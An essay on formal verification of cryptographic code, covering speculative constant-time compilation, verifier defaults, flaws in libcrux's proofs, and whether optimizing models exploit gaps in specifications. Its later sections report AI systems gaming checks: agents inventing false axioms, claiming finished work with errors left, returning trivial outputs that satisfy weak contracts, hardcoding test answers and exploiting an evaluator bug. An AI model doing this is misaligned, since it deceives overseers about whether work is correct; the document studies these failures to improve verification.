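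The constant-time simulation in *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* checks step by step that compilation preserves the constant-time property. It follows two runs of the source program alongside two runs of the compiled program. Whenever the source runs leak the same information, the compiled runs must also leak the same information as each other. The proof can reuse the existing proof of the compiler's ordinary correctness.

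Barthe, Blazy and colleagues applied these ideas to CompCert. Version 3.4 did not preserve the constant-time property. For example, to compare two 64-bit numbers on a 32-bit processor, it compared the upper halves and then branched to decide whether the lower halves mattered. They replaced such branches with conditional moves and proved in Coq that the modified compiler preserves the property from a large subset of C to x86 assembly. They adapted the usual simulation for 16 of the 17 compiler passes, and only the pass that arranges the program into a linear list of instructions needed the full simulation with four runs. Their leakage model includes branches and addresses but not the operands of divisions, so the theorem does not cover leaks like KyberSlash.

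*Formalization of security* (2026) reports a similar machine-checked proof for the compiler of Jasmin, a low-level language for cryptography. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) lays the groundwork for carrying proofs of cryptographic security from Jasmin source code to assembly.

Few developers benefit from these theorems so far. According to Schneider and colleagues, compilers with such guarantees produce slower code and support fewer processors than GCC and LLVM. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues think mainstream compilers are unlikely to adopt the guarantees.

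### Instructions that should never run

Even a constant-time proof about the assembly code may not be enough, because a processor can execute instructions that would never run under the program's semantics. When a branch depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, the processor predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and takes the correct path. This restores the registers and memory but leaves changes in the cache.

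In this code, n is the length of the array `a`:

```
if i < n {
  j := a[i];
  x := b[j];
}
```

Suppose a program reads `a[i]` only inside a branch that requires i < n, where n is the length of the array, and then uses the value to choose the address of a second read. A verifier can assume that i < n inside the branch, so it can prove that `a[i]` stays within the array. But the processor may execute the branch before it has compared i with n. If i is too large, the first read can fetch a secret from beyond the end of the array, and the address of the second read then depends on that secret. The processor discards the results of both reads, but the second read leaves traces in the cache. Spectre attacks use such traces to recover the secret.

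Speculative constant-time extends the constant-time policy to these mispredicted paths. Let leakage(s, d) be what an attacker observes when the program starts with input s and d lists the choices the processor makes while speculating. In the definitions used by Blanco, Ducruet and colleagues (2025), in *FSLH*, and others, the requirement is:

```
for all inputs s1 and s2, and every list d:
    public(s1) = public(s2)
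    implies  leakage(s1, d) = leakage(s2, d)
```

The list d specifies which way the processor goes at each branch. If a mispredicted path reads outside an array, d also specifies which memory the read reaches. Because the condition must hold for every d, the proof does not depend on how a particular processor makes its predictions.

The example satisfies the ordinary constant-time policy when i, n and the arrays are public, but it violates speculative constant-time. A program that is not constant-time cannot satisfy speculative constant-time either. For such programs, *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) uses speculative noninterference, which requires only that speculation reveal no more than the program reveals without it.

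### Fences and load hardening

A speculation fence is an instruction that makes the processor wait until it has checked its predictions. A fence at the start of the branch above would stop the leak, but fences also delay harmless work.

Speculative load hardening instead lets the processor continue, and hides any value that it may have read by mistake:

```
m := 0;
if i < n {
  m := (i < n) ? m : -1;     // a conditional move
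  j := a[i] | m;
  x := b[j];
}
```

Processors do not predict the outcome of a conditional move, so m is right even on a mispredicted path. If i < n, m stays 0 and j is `a[i]` as before. Otherwise m becomes −1, all ones in binary, which makes j all ones whatever `a[i]` contained, so the address of the second read no longer depends on the secret.

Without speculation, the program enters the branch only if i < n, so m is always 0 and a compiler can delete the added instructions without changing any result. Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues show in *Preservation of Speculative Constant-time by Compilation* (2025) that GCC 12.3 does this at its first optimization level.

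Turning optimization off can cause a different problem. GCC then keeps local variables in memory, where a mispredicted write past the end of an array can replace a harmless index with a secret. In the source program, no array write could reach that index.

Jasmin's compiler also had a gap. To save memory, it lets two arrays share the same space if the program never needs both at once. If a public array takes the place of a secret one, and a mispredicted path skips the code that initializes the public array, the program can read the old secret as if it were public.

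Arranz Olmos and colleagues closed this gap by assuming that, even in the source program, a mispredicted read of uninitialized memory may return any value in memory, including a secret. They then proved in Coq that nine compiler passes preserve speculative constant-time. As before, the source's leakage must determine the compiled program's leakage, but now every list of speculative choices for the compiled program must also correspond to one for the source. The proof covers a small compiler modeled on Jasmin's, not the full one. They also updated Jasmin's type checker and adapted every implementation in its cryptographic library with little effort and no loss of speed.

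Register allocation, which moves values to memory when the processor runs out of registers, is harder to make safe. Jasmin avoids the problem by having programmers decide which variables go in registers (*SNIP*, 2024).

### What protection costs

The cost depends mostly on how much a program has to protect:

| Protection | Programs measured | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fences throughout | General benchmarks | About 300% |
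| Ultimate load hardening | General benchmarks | About 150% |
| Selective load hardening | Constant-time cryptography | Typically under 1% |

The first two figures come from earlier measurements that *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) cites. Ultimate load hardening treats all data as secret and masks branch conditions as well as addresses. Selective load hardening masks only values that are public in normal execution but could become secret on a mispredicted path. It doesn't need to mask arithmetic on secrets, because constant-time code never uses the results in a branch or address.

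Blanco and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method that gives constant-time code the low-overhead protection and adds stronger masking where other programs branch on secrets or use them as addresses. They proved in Rocq, for a small language, that the protected program leaks no more with speculation than the original does without it. While working on the proofs, they found a flaw in one form of selective hardening, which masked the addresses of reads but not of writes. A write on a mispredicted path could put a secret key into a public array, where a later valid read could expose it.

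*VellSSLH* (Priya, 2026) brings machine-checked selective protection to C. Programmers mark inputs as public or secret, and the tool adds the masks to LLVM's intermediate code. A checker proved sound in Rocq then confirms that this code is speculative constant-time. On 24 cryptographic functions and components, the resulting code ran 4% faster on average than code protected by LLVM's own load hardening, although LLVM's version was clearly faster in eight cases. Protecting X25519, a common key-exchange function, increased its running time by 1.86%.

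The proof stops at the intermediate code, before LLVM assigns registers. Priya therefore changed the later stages so that they never move the variable m to memory, because reading back an old value of 0 on a mispredicted path would switch off the protection. The proof does not cover these changes.

Load hardening detects mispredicted branches, but processors speculate in other ways too. For instance, a read may go ahead before an earlier write to the same address has finished, and return an old secret that the write was supposed to erase. Software cannot detect this, so Davoli and colleagues designed a processor instruction, `dfence x`, which withholds the value of register x from later instructions until that value no longer depends on a prediction. They also proved that a type system can check whether programmers have put the instruction in the right places. On cryptographic code running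 on a research processor, `dfence` increased running time by less than 1% on average. Turning off this kind of speculation altogether increased it by as much as 56% in their tests. Commercial processors do not have the instruction.

Processors also predict the targets of function calls and returns. In *Triosecuris*, Baumann, Kim and colleagues (2026) combine load hardening with existing hardware checks to detect mistakes in these predictions, and prove that the protection holds down to the machine code of a simple model computer. They have not built it into a real compiler, so its performance overhead is unknown.

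A program can also be safe against each kind of speculation separately but not against two together. Fabian and colleagues give an example that leaks only if the processor both mispredicts a branch and performs a read before an earlier write. Their tool, Spectector, can check for such combinations in x86 assembly code. A proof of speculative constant-time still covers only the kinds of speculation in its model, which may be incomplete because nobody outside the manufacturers knows exactly how current processors speculate, and new processors may speculate in new ways.

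## What verifiers assume by default, and what verified libraries claim

Programmers usually leave a property out of a contract because they did not think to mention it. The verifier's defaults then determine whether the contract permits or forbids the unmentioned behavior.

The contract for `Contains` has no frame condition, and in Dafny this forbids the method to change the caller's array. The default is the opposite in Low\*, the part of F\* in which the HACL\* developers wrote most of their library. A Low\* postcondition relates the memory before the call, h0, to the memory afterwards, h1:

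```
ensures (fun h0 found h1 ->
  modifies loc_none h0 h1 /\
  (found <==> occurs key a h0))
```

Here `loc_none` is the empty set of locations, so the second line rules out any change to existing memory. If the programmer leaves that line out, the contract allows the function to sort the array or fill it with zeros. Both languages can state the frame condition, but when the programmer omits it, Dafny forbids changes to existing memory while Low\* allows them.

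### Defaults and waivers in five tools

The table uses three descriptions:

- "Checked" means that the tool rejects code without a proof. The name in parentheses is what a programmer writes to permit the behavior.
- "On request" means that the tool checks the property only if the programmer uses the feature in parentheses.
- "Not expressible" means that contracts have no term for the property, so the programmer has to build a model of it, as the ghost result `steps` did for running time.

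| Property | Dafny | Verus | Lean | F\* | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | Checked (`decreases *`) | Checked (`exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`) | Checked (`partial`) | Checked in pure code (`Dv`) | Functions checked; procedures on request (`Always_Terminates`) |
| Changes to existing memory | Checked (`modifies`) | Checked (`&mut`) | Checked (`IO`, `ST`) | Checked in pure code; on request in Low\* (`modifies`) | Parameters checked (`in out`); global variables on request (`Global`) |
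| Integer overflow | Checked for bounded types (`bv32`) | Checked (`wrapping_add`) | On request (a theorem about the range) | Checked (`add_mod`) | Checked (modular types) |
| Running time | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible |
| Input and output | Printing on request (`--track-print-effects`) | Not expressible | Checked (`IO`) | Checked in pure code (`ML`) | On request (`Global`) |
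| Data races | On request (`{:concurrent}`) | Checked (`external_body`) | Checked in pure code | On request (the Pulse sublanguage) | Checked |
| Secret-dependent timing | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | On request (HACL\*'s secret integers) | Not expressible |
| Waivers for any proof | `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` | `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` | `sorry`, `axiom` | `assume`, `admit`, `--admit_smt_queries true` | `pragma Assume`, `SPARK_Mode => Off` |

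Dafny's `int` and Lean's `Nat` stay unbounded in the compiled program, so they never overflow. Lean's `UInt32` wraps around on overflow without a warning. F\* has an entry for timing only because HACL\* supplies a library of secret types.

Dafny and Verus both check termination, but they give different guarantees. According to Dafny's reference manual, a method that calls a possibly nonterminating method must itself carry the waiver `decreases *`, so the waiver appears in every caller's contract. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes its termination check as a lint, because the check examines each function on the assumption that the functions it calls terminate. If `contains` calls `helper`, and `helper` has a waiver and loops forever, Verus still accepts `contains` without a waiver, and anyone who reads only `contains` will think it terminates.

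Lean's `partial` makes functional proofs harder. It hides the function's definition from the logic, so people can prove only what follows from the result's type. An endless `Contains` that returns a `Bool` therefore cannot pass as correct in Lean, although it can in Dafny. But a programmer can move the postcondition into the type, so that the function returns a Boolean together with a proof that it is the right answer. Lean accepts an endless `partial` function of that type as long as it can show that a right answer exists. (A newer keyword, `partial_fixpoint`, allows proofs about some functions that may not terminate.)

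Defaults also change between versions. GNATprove did not attempt to prove termination at all when AdaCore described it in 2013.

Reviewers can find waivers with `dafny audit`, which lists places where a Dafny program assumes something without proof. In Lean, `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`. The Lean command does not list functions that a programmer has told the compiler to replace with other code, so a clean result covers the theorem but not the compiled program.

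### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

A project's build files can override all these defaults. The best-documented example is libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and its companion hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a public key. Nine are in code that nobody had verified, and four are in the specifications and proofs themselves. (As Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains, the company moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off that June, which is why Kobeissi's revised texts refer to CE Labs.)

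One of the nine is an integer overflow. hpke-rs numbers its messages and derives a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key, from each number. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), from Kobeissi's consultancy Symbolic Software, explains the bug. The counter had 32 bits, but the overflow check compared it with 2^96 − 1, which a 32-bit number can never reach. After 2^32 messages, or about 50 days at a thousand a second, the counter in a release build would return to 0 and hpke-rs would reuse nonces. With the AES-GCM cipher, an attacker could then learn the XOR of two messages that share a nonce and recover the key that authenticates them.

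Verus or F\* would have rejected the addition by default, but nobody had run a verifier on this code. The maintainers' advisory, in a GCVE record, credits Kobeissi and reports a switch to a 64-bit counter. At a million messages a second, that counter would take more than 500,000 years to wrap.

Other bugs among the nine were also just outside what the proofs covered. One, an error in byte order, caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum protocol. In another, the verified decryption function correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but an unverified wrapper then crashed. The correct error handling was commented out on the next line.

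### Proofs that nobody ran

In the verified part of libcrux, the specification of ML-KEM contained an arithmetic error. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3328 into d bits. To decompress y, it multiplies by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest integer. Adding half the divisor before rounding down gives the right result, but the specification added 1664, which is half of 3329:

```
standard:        (3329*y + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d
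specification:   (3329*y + 1664) / 2^d

                 d = 1, y = 0     d = 10, y = 1
standard               0                3
specification        832                4
```

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) states that the two formulas disagree on every input for each d that ML-KEM uses. This is true except for d = 11, where they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

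The Rust code used the correct formula, so no sound proof could show that it met this specification. The project's status table nevertheless listed the module as fully verified. The build file had configured F\* to admit the module's proofs without checking them.

A second error in the specification left out an encryption step. A third fault was a false lemma, which stated that 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, always fit in a single bit. The build classed that module as slow to verify and skipped slow modules unless someone set `VERIFY_SLOW_MODULES` to `yes`. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script or automated test that set it. The status table had "yes" in every column for this module, but a comment at the top of its source file gave the status as "Lax", meaning F\* had not checked the proofs.

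### Cryspen's reply, and the interests on both sides

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen after the first findings but before these. He mainly argues that proofs cover only the modules they name, and that bugs in verified projects tend to appear around those modules. His evidence is nine years of HACL\*, which has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. Most of the bugs that users found were in the stubs, and the developers twice had to correct a specification. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in verified distributed systems, so this part of the reply is convincing.

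Two of Bhargavan's other statements are harder to defend. He wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. This is true in a narrow sense, because the Rust code was correct in all three ML-KEM cases and users' encryption was unaffected, but nobody had verified that code. He also wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen merges it. If Symbolic Software read the build files correctly, that was untrue of the slow modules.

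Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, which competes directly with hpke-rs. Cryspen, since renamed pereq, is building a commercial verification product with a European grant. According to Symbolic Software, Bhargavan also wrote the faulty ML-KEM specification. These interests are a reason to give less weight to what each side says about the other's motives, but they do not affect the bugs, since anyone can check the arithmetic above. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) separately records fixes for several of the faults outside the proofs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which firmly takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

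Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of AWS's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they managed these failures, including how systematically they documented the limits of their proofs, whether automated tests ran the proofs, and how clearly they told users what was verified. This comparison is more useful to someone choosing a library than the count of thirteen, because every verified library has unverified code around it.

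### CryptoProver

AI has made proofs of this kind much easier to produce. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) describe CryptoProver, a system that directs a coding agent to write proofs for Verus. They applied it to curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that Signal uses. People supplied the contracts for the public functions and a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and 48 axioms. Using Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver wrote all the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $466.99. All 2,031 Verus checks then passed, and the executable code had not changed.

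The library's developers had reported that an earlier verification took three people five months. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing that directly with the 11.4 hours, because the five months are calendar time and the 11.4 hours began only after people had prepared the contracts, the trusted library and the proof order.

An earlier version of CryptoProver misused waivers. It reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations, but an audit found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of those axioms were false. One stated, with no precondition, that any bytes were the compressed form of any point on the curve. The prompt had forbidden new axioms, but no program enforced the rule. CryptoProver now rejects any round of work that adds an axiom, an `assume` or an `external_body`, or that changes the specification under proof. When Sun and colleagues gave the same model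 the same task without their checks and tools, the run cost $1,117.17 and the model reported that it had finished, although seven errors remained.

Sun and colleagues state that the result is functional correctness against the supplied contracts. It does not cover constant-time execution, resistance to side channels, the security of the cryptography or the adequacy of the contracts. CryptoProver also verified the portable version of a ChaCha20 cipher implementation in 15 minutes for $4.14, but not the faster versions written for particular processors, so programs that use those versions run unverified code.

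### Aeneas and SymCrypt

Ho and colleagues cover much more code in their work on Microsoft's SymCrypt, with 16,680 lines of Rust and about 237,000 lines of Lean. They prove that the code meets formal versions of the published standards and never panics. Aeneas also replaces Lean's default with a stricter one by treating every overflow as a failure.

AI agents wrote most of the proofs but could not edit the specifications without human approval. Reviewers can concentrate on the main theorems and the 2,827 lines that state the standards and the assumed behavior of special processor instructions. Ho and colleagues also test their specifications against official test vectors, which are sample inputs with known outputs.

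Ho and colleagues are equally specific about their assumptions. Aeneas does not support concurrency or raw pointers, so people have to model any function that uses them. One such function erases secrets from memory. It uses raw pointers and external code so that the compiler cannot remove the erasure as useless work. The proof takes as an axiom that this function sets every element to 0. Ho and colleagues also trust the Rust compiler and the translation into Lean, and assume that callers meet the preconditions.

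Timing was out of scope here too. The developers wrote the code in constant-time style, and SymCrypt's compiled binaries undergo fuzzing and symbolic execution for known leaks on x86-64 processors. Ho and colleagues call this informal protection. Bhargavan likewise offers no formal guarantee about side channels in compiled libcrux, and asks users concerned about them to contact Cryspen first.

### Timing in other verified code

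What a proof covers depends on what its developers choose to model. Verified Garbage (November 2026) is an experimental cryptographic library that language models wrote in assembly for six processor families. Lean has no built-in notion of timing, but the library's developers modeled each instruction set in it and proved that the code is both correct and constant-time under those models. Language models also wrote the specifications, which people then reviewed. Because the proofs are about assembly, no optimizing compiler can later turn a mask into a branch.

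Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the compiled machine code of Signal's protocol library. One is forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if someone later steals a key. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines. But VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists side-channel attacks, key generation, group chats and the phone apps among the proofs' omissions. "Verified" therefore has two meanings for Signal. CryptoProver proved that a library beneath it computes the right values, and AlphaProof Code proved that the protocol code provides its main security guarantees. Neither result shows that an attacker learns nothing from how long the code takes to run.

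A proof can also cover safety and leave out functional correctness. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these proofs rule out crashes and memory errors only for 239 specific entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of RISC-V processors and Linux. A decompressor that exited without processing its input would satisfy such a theorem.

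### What a statement of scope should list

libcrux did publish a statement of scope, in the form of its status table. The table was wrong because it did not reflect what the build actually checked. To rely on a verified library, a user needs to know:

- the exact version and build that the proof covers, including the processors and any faster variants it leaves out;
- for each property in the table of defaults, whether the project proved it, tested it or did neither, since users may otherwise take an omission for a guarantee;
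- which specification the project used, and how people compared it with the standard (running the libcrux specification on official test vectors would very likely have exposed the decompression error);
- what callers must ensure, such as preconditions and limits on input size;
- every axiom and waiver, in a list that a tool generates from the source;
- the compilers, translators and hardware models that the proof trusts;
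- the command that checks every proof, and when it last succeeded without skipping a module.

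## Which omissions matter most when an optimizing model writes the code

A statement of scope tells users which properties nobody has proved. If a person wrote the code, many of those properties will be acceptable anyway, because programmers avoid endless loops and absurdly slow algorithms whether or not a contract forbids them. An optimizing model, whose training or search selects code by a measured score, gives users less reason to expect this. The argument for expecting trouble has four premises:

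1. The specification is silent on some property, such as running time.
2. The score counts only what the specification covers.
3. Programs that are worse in that property can reach a high score more cheaply, for example because they are easier to prove correct.
4. The search is strong enough to find such programs.

If all four premises hold, the property should get worse as optimization continues. Premise 1 holds for most contracts and most of these properties, and premise 2 holds whenever the verifier's verdict is the whole score. It is harder to tell whether worse programs are easier to produce and whether models find them.

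### The theorem behind the argument

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about, and give a machine a proxy, an objective that mentions only J of them, with J < L. They assume that:

- the person's utility rises whenever any attribute rises, and the proxy rises whenever any attribute it mentions rises;
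- resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them;
- each attribute has a lower bound;
- the machine eventually pushes the proxy as high as the resources allow.

If the world then settles into a final state, every attribute not included in the proxy is at its lower bound. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its bound. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the machine could use to raise an attribute that is included in the proxy. The proxy could therefore still go up, so this was not the final state.

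To show that the person also ends up worse off, the main theorem adds a condition called compactness. For every utility level u, the feasible states that give the person at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at or above u. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

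That last proviso matters a great deal, as a small example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. Utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither attribute can go below 0, and the machine maximizes only the proxy, x. It ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with x = y = 3 (utility 6), but a small gain for someone who started with x = y = 2 (utility 4). If y could fall to −10, x would reach only about 4.32, and utility would drop to about −5.7.

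Neth also objects that compactness rules out every utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can do harm under those too. The theorem describes the end result of optimization but not how quickly optimization reaches it.

For code, the lower bound is the worst value a property can take. A terminating program can be arbitrarily slow, but a method whose only secret is a 16-byte token can reveal at most 16 bytes of secret data.

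The theorem assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, which fits code poorly. For a model, the scarce resource is the effort of finding a program and a proof that the verifier accepts, and some good properties, such as not writing a password to a log file, require no extra effort. So the theorem cannot establish premise 3, which has to be checked separately for each property.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy score can always increase. A verifier only accepts or rejects a program, so once a program passes, sacrificing properties the specification omits can't raise its score. The pressure to sacrifice them remains on tasks the model often fails, and wherever the score also rewards speed, brevity or fewer attempts.

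### Training on a verifier's verdict

Reinforcement learning scores a model's many attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Tan (2026) used it in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* to train a 7-billion-parameter model to complete Dafny methods for programming problems. A verified program earned the full reward, and one that compiled without verifying earned part of it. Changing the contract or writing `assume false` earned nothing. Over about 200,000 calls to Dafny, the average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

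Tan then read the run's logged outputs for the five held-out problems. The verified outputs were often only a line or two long and hardly changed between checkpoints. One problem, about packing cowbells, had the postcondition `result >= 0`, and the model being trained answered `result := 0` and received the reward. DafnyCert had produced the same replacement for the ladder problem to show that the ladder problem's contract was weak.

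Another problem asked for the remaining area of a farm, and the model called a function in the contract that already computed it. Tan counts both cases as specification hacking, but the farm program gives users correct answers.

Five problems are too few to show how much of the rise came from shortcuts, and the partial reward for compiling makes the total harder to interpret. For a follow-up run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 whose contracts seemed faithful, were not trivial, and did not give away too much of the solution. On these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Comparing the two runs does not measure hacking directly, because the follow-up also drew tasks from more sources, excluded the easiest ones, and used a different output format. But the result does suggest that a good part of the first run's reward depended on bad contracts.

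### Shortcuts without training

Prompted models take such shortcuts too. One Lean task in the benchmark from Bursuc and colleagues was supposed to require a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. In ordinary notation, its contract was:

```
for every x:  x in result  <==>  (x in l  and  x occurs exactly once in result)
result is sorted
```

The model returned the empty list. No x is in the empty list or occurs once in it, so both sides of the first line are false for every x, and the contract holds. Any sorted selection of distinct elements from the input would also pass. The example in the task file, 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123, has six distinct values, so the contract allows 2^6 = 64 results, only one of which is correct.

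Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of the successful programs and judged that about 9% of the contracts were too weak. They regard the programs that met those contracts as valid solutions to tasks other than the intended ones.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme figure. The paper reproduces an existing system in which a model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes Dafny that a compiler then translates into Python. On HumanEval, a set of simple Python problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. This is probably due more to the prompt than to the model, because the example method in the prompt had no postcondition either.

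In the same experiment, however, 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's tests, even though a program that always returned 0 would have verified without a postcondition. An empty contract does little harm if the model tries to solve the task and the search stops at the first program that verifies, because nothing then favors a worse program.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system that requires each postcondition to refer to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may explain some of these failures, but faults in the translation to Rust or in the test setup could also contribute.

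### When the score penalizes triviality

One result seems to count against the argument. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write contracts for existing Dafny code and then analysed 115 failures by one model. Only 4 involved trivial specifications such as `ensures true`. Another 60 specifications were too weak, and Dafny could not verify the remaining 51.

However, this was after Yan and colleagues had changed the reward. When the reward depended only on compiling and verifying, a growing share of outputs verified, but the quality of the specifications kept falling. The models dropped clauses that were hard to prove and added trivial ones like `500 <= 5000`. The new reward also required a specification to accept every input that a reference specification accepted and to promise at least as much about the output. Trivial specifications became rare once they were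 no longer rewarded. If the argument is right, this is what should happen when premise 2 is false, so the finding supports the argument more than it undermines it.

A related method, *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), needs no reference specification at training time. It runs the existing code on sample inputs, replaces the outputs with wrong ones, and rewards specifications for rejecting the altered pairs. If the code finds the maximum of a list and the input is 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5, a good specification should reject 14, 100 and 3 as outputs. But both methods judge specifications only by the inputs and outputs they allow, so they would give full marks to a specification that rejects every wrong answer but lets the code make a trillion comparisons.

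### From weak contracts to silent ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns weak or missing postconditions, so it only suggests what will happen with properties that postconditions don't cover, such as running time. A model can save almost all the work when a weak contract allows it to skip the problem entirely. It can save less under a strong contract that omits running time, because the code must still produce the right answer.

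The closest evidence on properties that specifications leave out comes from Breen and colleagues. Most of their verified competition programs ran out of time or memory, but they did not measure whether programs became slower as selection grew stronger. None of these studies ran a direct experiment, which would train a model on the verifier's verdict, using only contracts certified as strong, and measure the running time, memory use and overflows of its programs at every checkpoint.

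### Do stronger models find more shortcuts?

Weak contracts need hardly any search, since small changes to a method were usually enough for DafnyCert. For harder cases, the best evidence comes from code that developers score with tests instead of proofs.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used tasks that require a model to fix a reported bug in a real Python project and use the project's tests to judge the fix. Rajan asked models to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug, and ran each patch to confirm that it behaved differently from the true fix. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a patch on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs.

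*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite. It tested coding agents on 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see the tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. Every model scored close to perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, but it did not disappear. Giving agents more search steps did not reliably reduce the gap.

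Some of the gap came from cheating. One agent presented a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs as a compiler. But an agent that tries honestly and fails to make its features work together also has a gap.

The two findings are compatible because the models had different instructions. Rajan's models were looking for wrong patches, while the agents in *SpecBench* were trying to pass tests in the easiest way. A more capable model is better at finding shortcuts, but it also needs them less because it is better at solving tasks without them. Greater capability therefore strengthens premise 4 and weakens premise 3. The danger is greatest in tasks near the limit of what a model can do, where it needs many attempts to solve the task properly but only one to take a shortcut.

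### What each omission saves

An optimizing model may produce a worse program because that program is easier to prove correct against the specification, because it runs faster and the score rewards speed, or because it serves some aim outside the score.

An endless loop is the extreme case of a program that is easy to prove, because under partial correctness the same few lines satisfy every contract. Slow algorithms save less proof work, but their loops follow the wording of the contract, so their invariants are easier to find. Ordinary scoring choices can strengthen the incentive to write programs that are easy to prove. In a later run, Tan allowed a larger model up to four attempts per problem and multiplied the reward by 0.75 for each extra one. If a slow algorithm verifies at the first attempt and a fast one at the third, the slow program earns 1 and the fast one about 0.56, although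 the discount was only meant to encourage efficient repairs.

Dafny's integers are unbounded, so a proof doesn't have to show that values stay in range. Bursuc and colleagues give this as one reason for the higher success rate in Dafny than in Verus. Leaving out the range proof is harmless in compiled Dafny, but not when someone ships a version that uses 32-bit integers.

After endless loops, ignoring other threads and power failures probably saves a model the most work. A sequential contract covers neither, so a model that leaves out locks or a file system's recovery log avoids some of the hardest proofs in the field, such as those for xv6 and FSCQ.

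Including running time in the score discourages slow algorithms, but it also rewards the model for removing any protection that the contract does not mention. Suppose a benchmark times the two versions of `Equal` on a 16-byte token with random wrong guesses. The version without an early exit always compares 16 bytes. The early-exit version compares about 1.004 on average, since only one guess in 256 gets past the first byte, so it would score much better even though it leaks the token. The score would also favor code that skips a disk sync, holds no lock or omits a speculation fence.

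Developers already score models on the speed of the GPU kernels they write, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were wrong, and the company acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory bug in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. A sound proof of functional correctness would have blocked that shortcut, but optimizing for speed could still have introduced problems the proof didn't cover, such as rounding errors or races between the chip's threads.

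Deliberate leaks are different because they save nothing. A `Find` that encodes the first PIN in its result needs extra code and proof, and scores no better than one that returns −1. A model would write it only if it had some further aim, perhaps because someone had tampered with its training data. The bound of log2 k bits per call limits what such a model could send through the results, but not through other channels.

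A model with no such aim can still weaken security by leaving things out. In a public training set, Rajan found a patch to an OAuth token endpoint, the part of a login service that issues access tokens. The patch dropped the endpoint's check for an encrypted connection and its check on the signature method. It passed the project's tests, so it became a training example for another model.

### A ranking

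An omission matters most when the model gains from it, ordinary tests miss it, and the result does serious harm. The table ranks the omissions by all three criteria combined. It assumes that the contract does not specify the property and that the verifier does not check it by default. If the verifier does check it, as Dafny does for termination, the omission is a concern only if the model can waive the check unnoticed.

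| Rank | Omission | What the model gains | Do ordinary tests catch it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other threads and crashes | Avoids very hard proofs; faster code | Rarely, because it depends on timing | Lost or corrupted data |
| 2 | Integer overflow | Avoids range proofs | Only with very large values | Wrong results, crashes, reused nonces |
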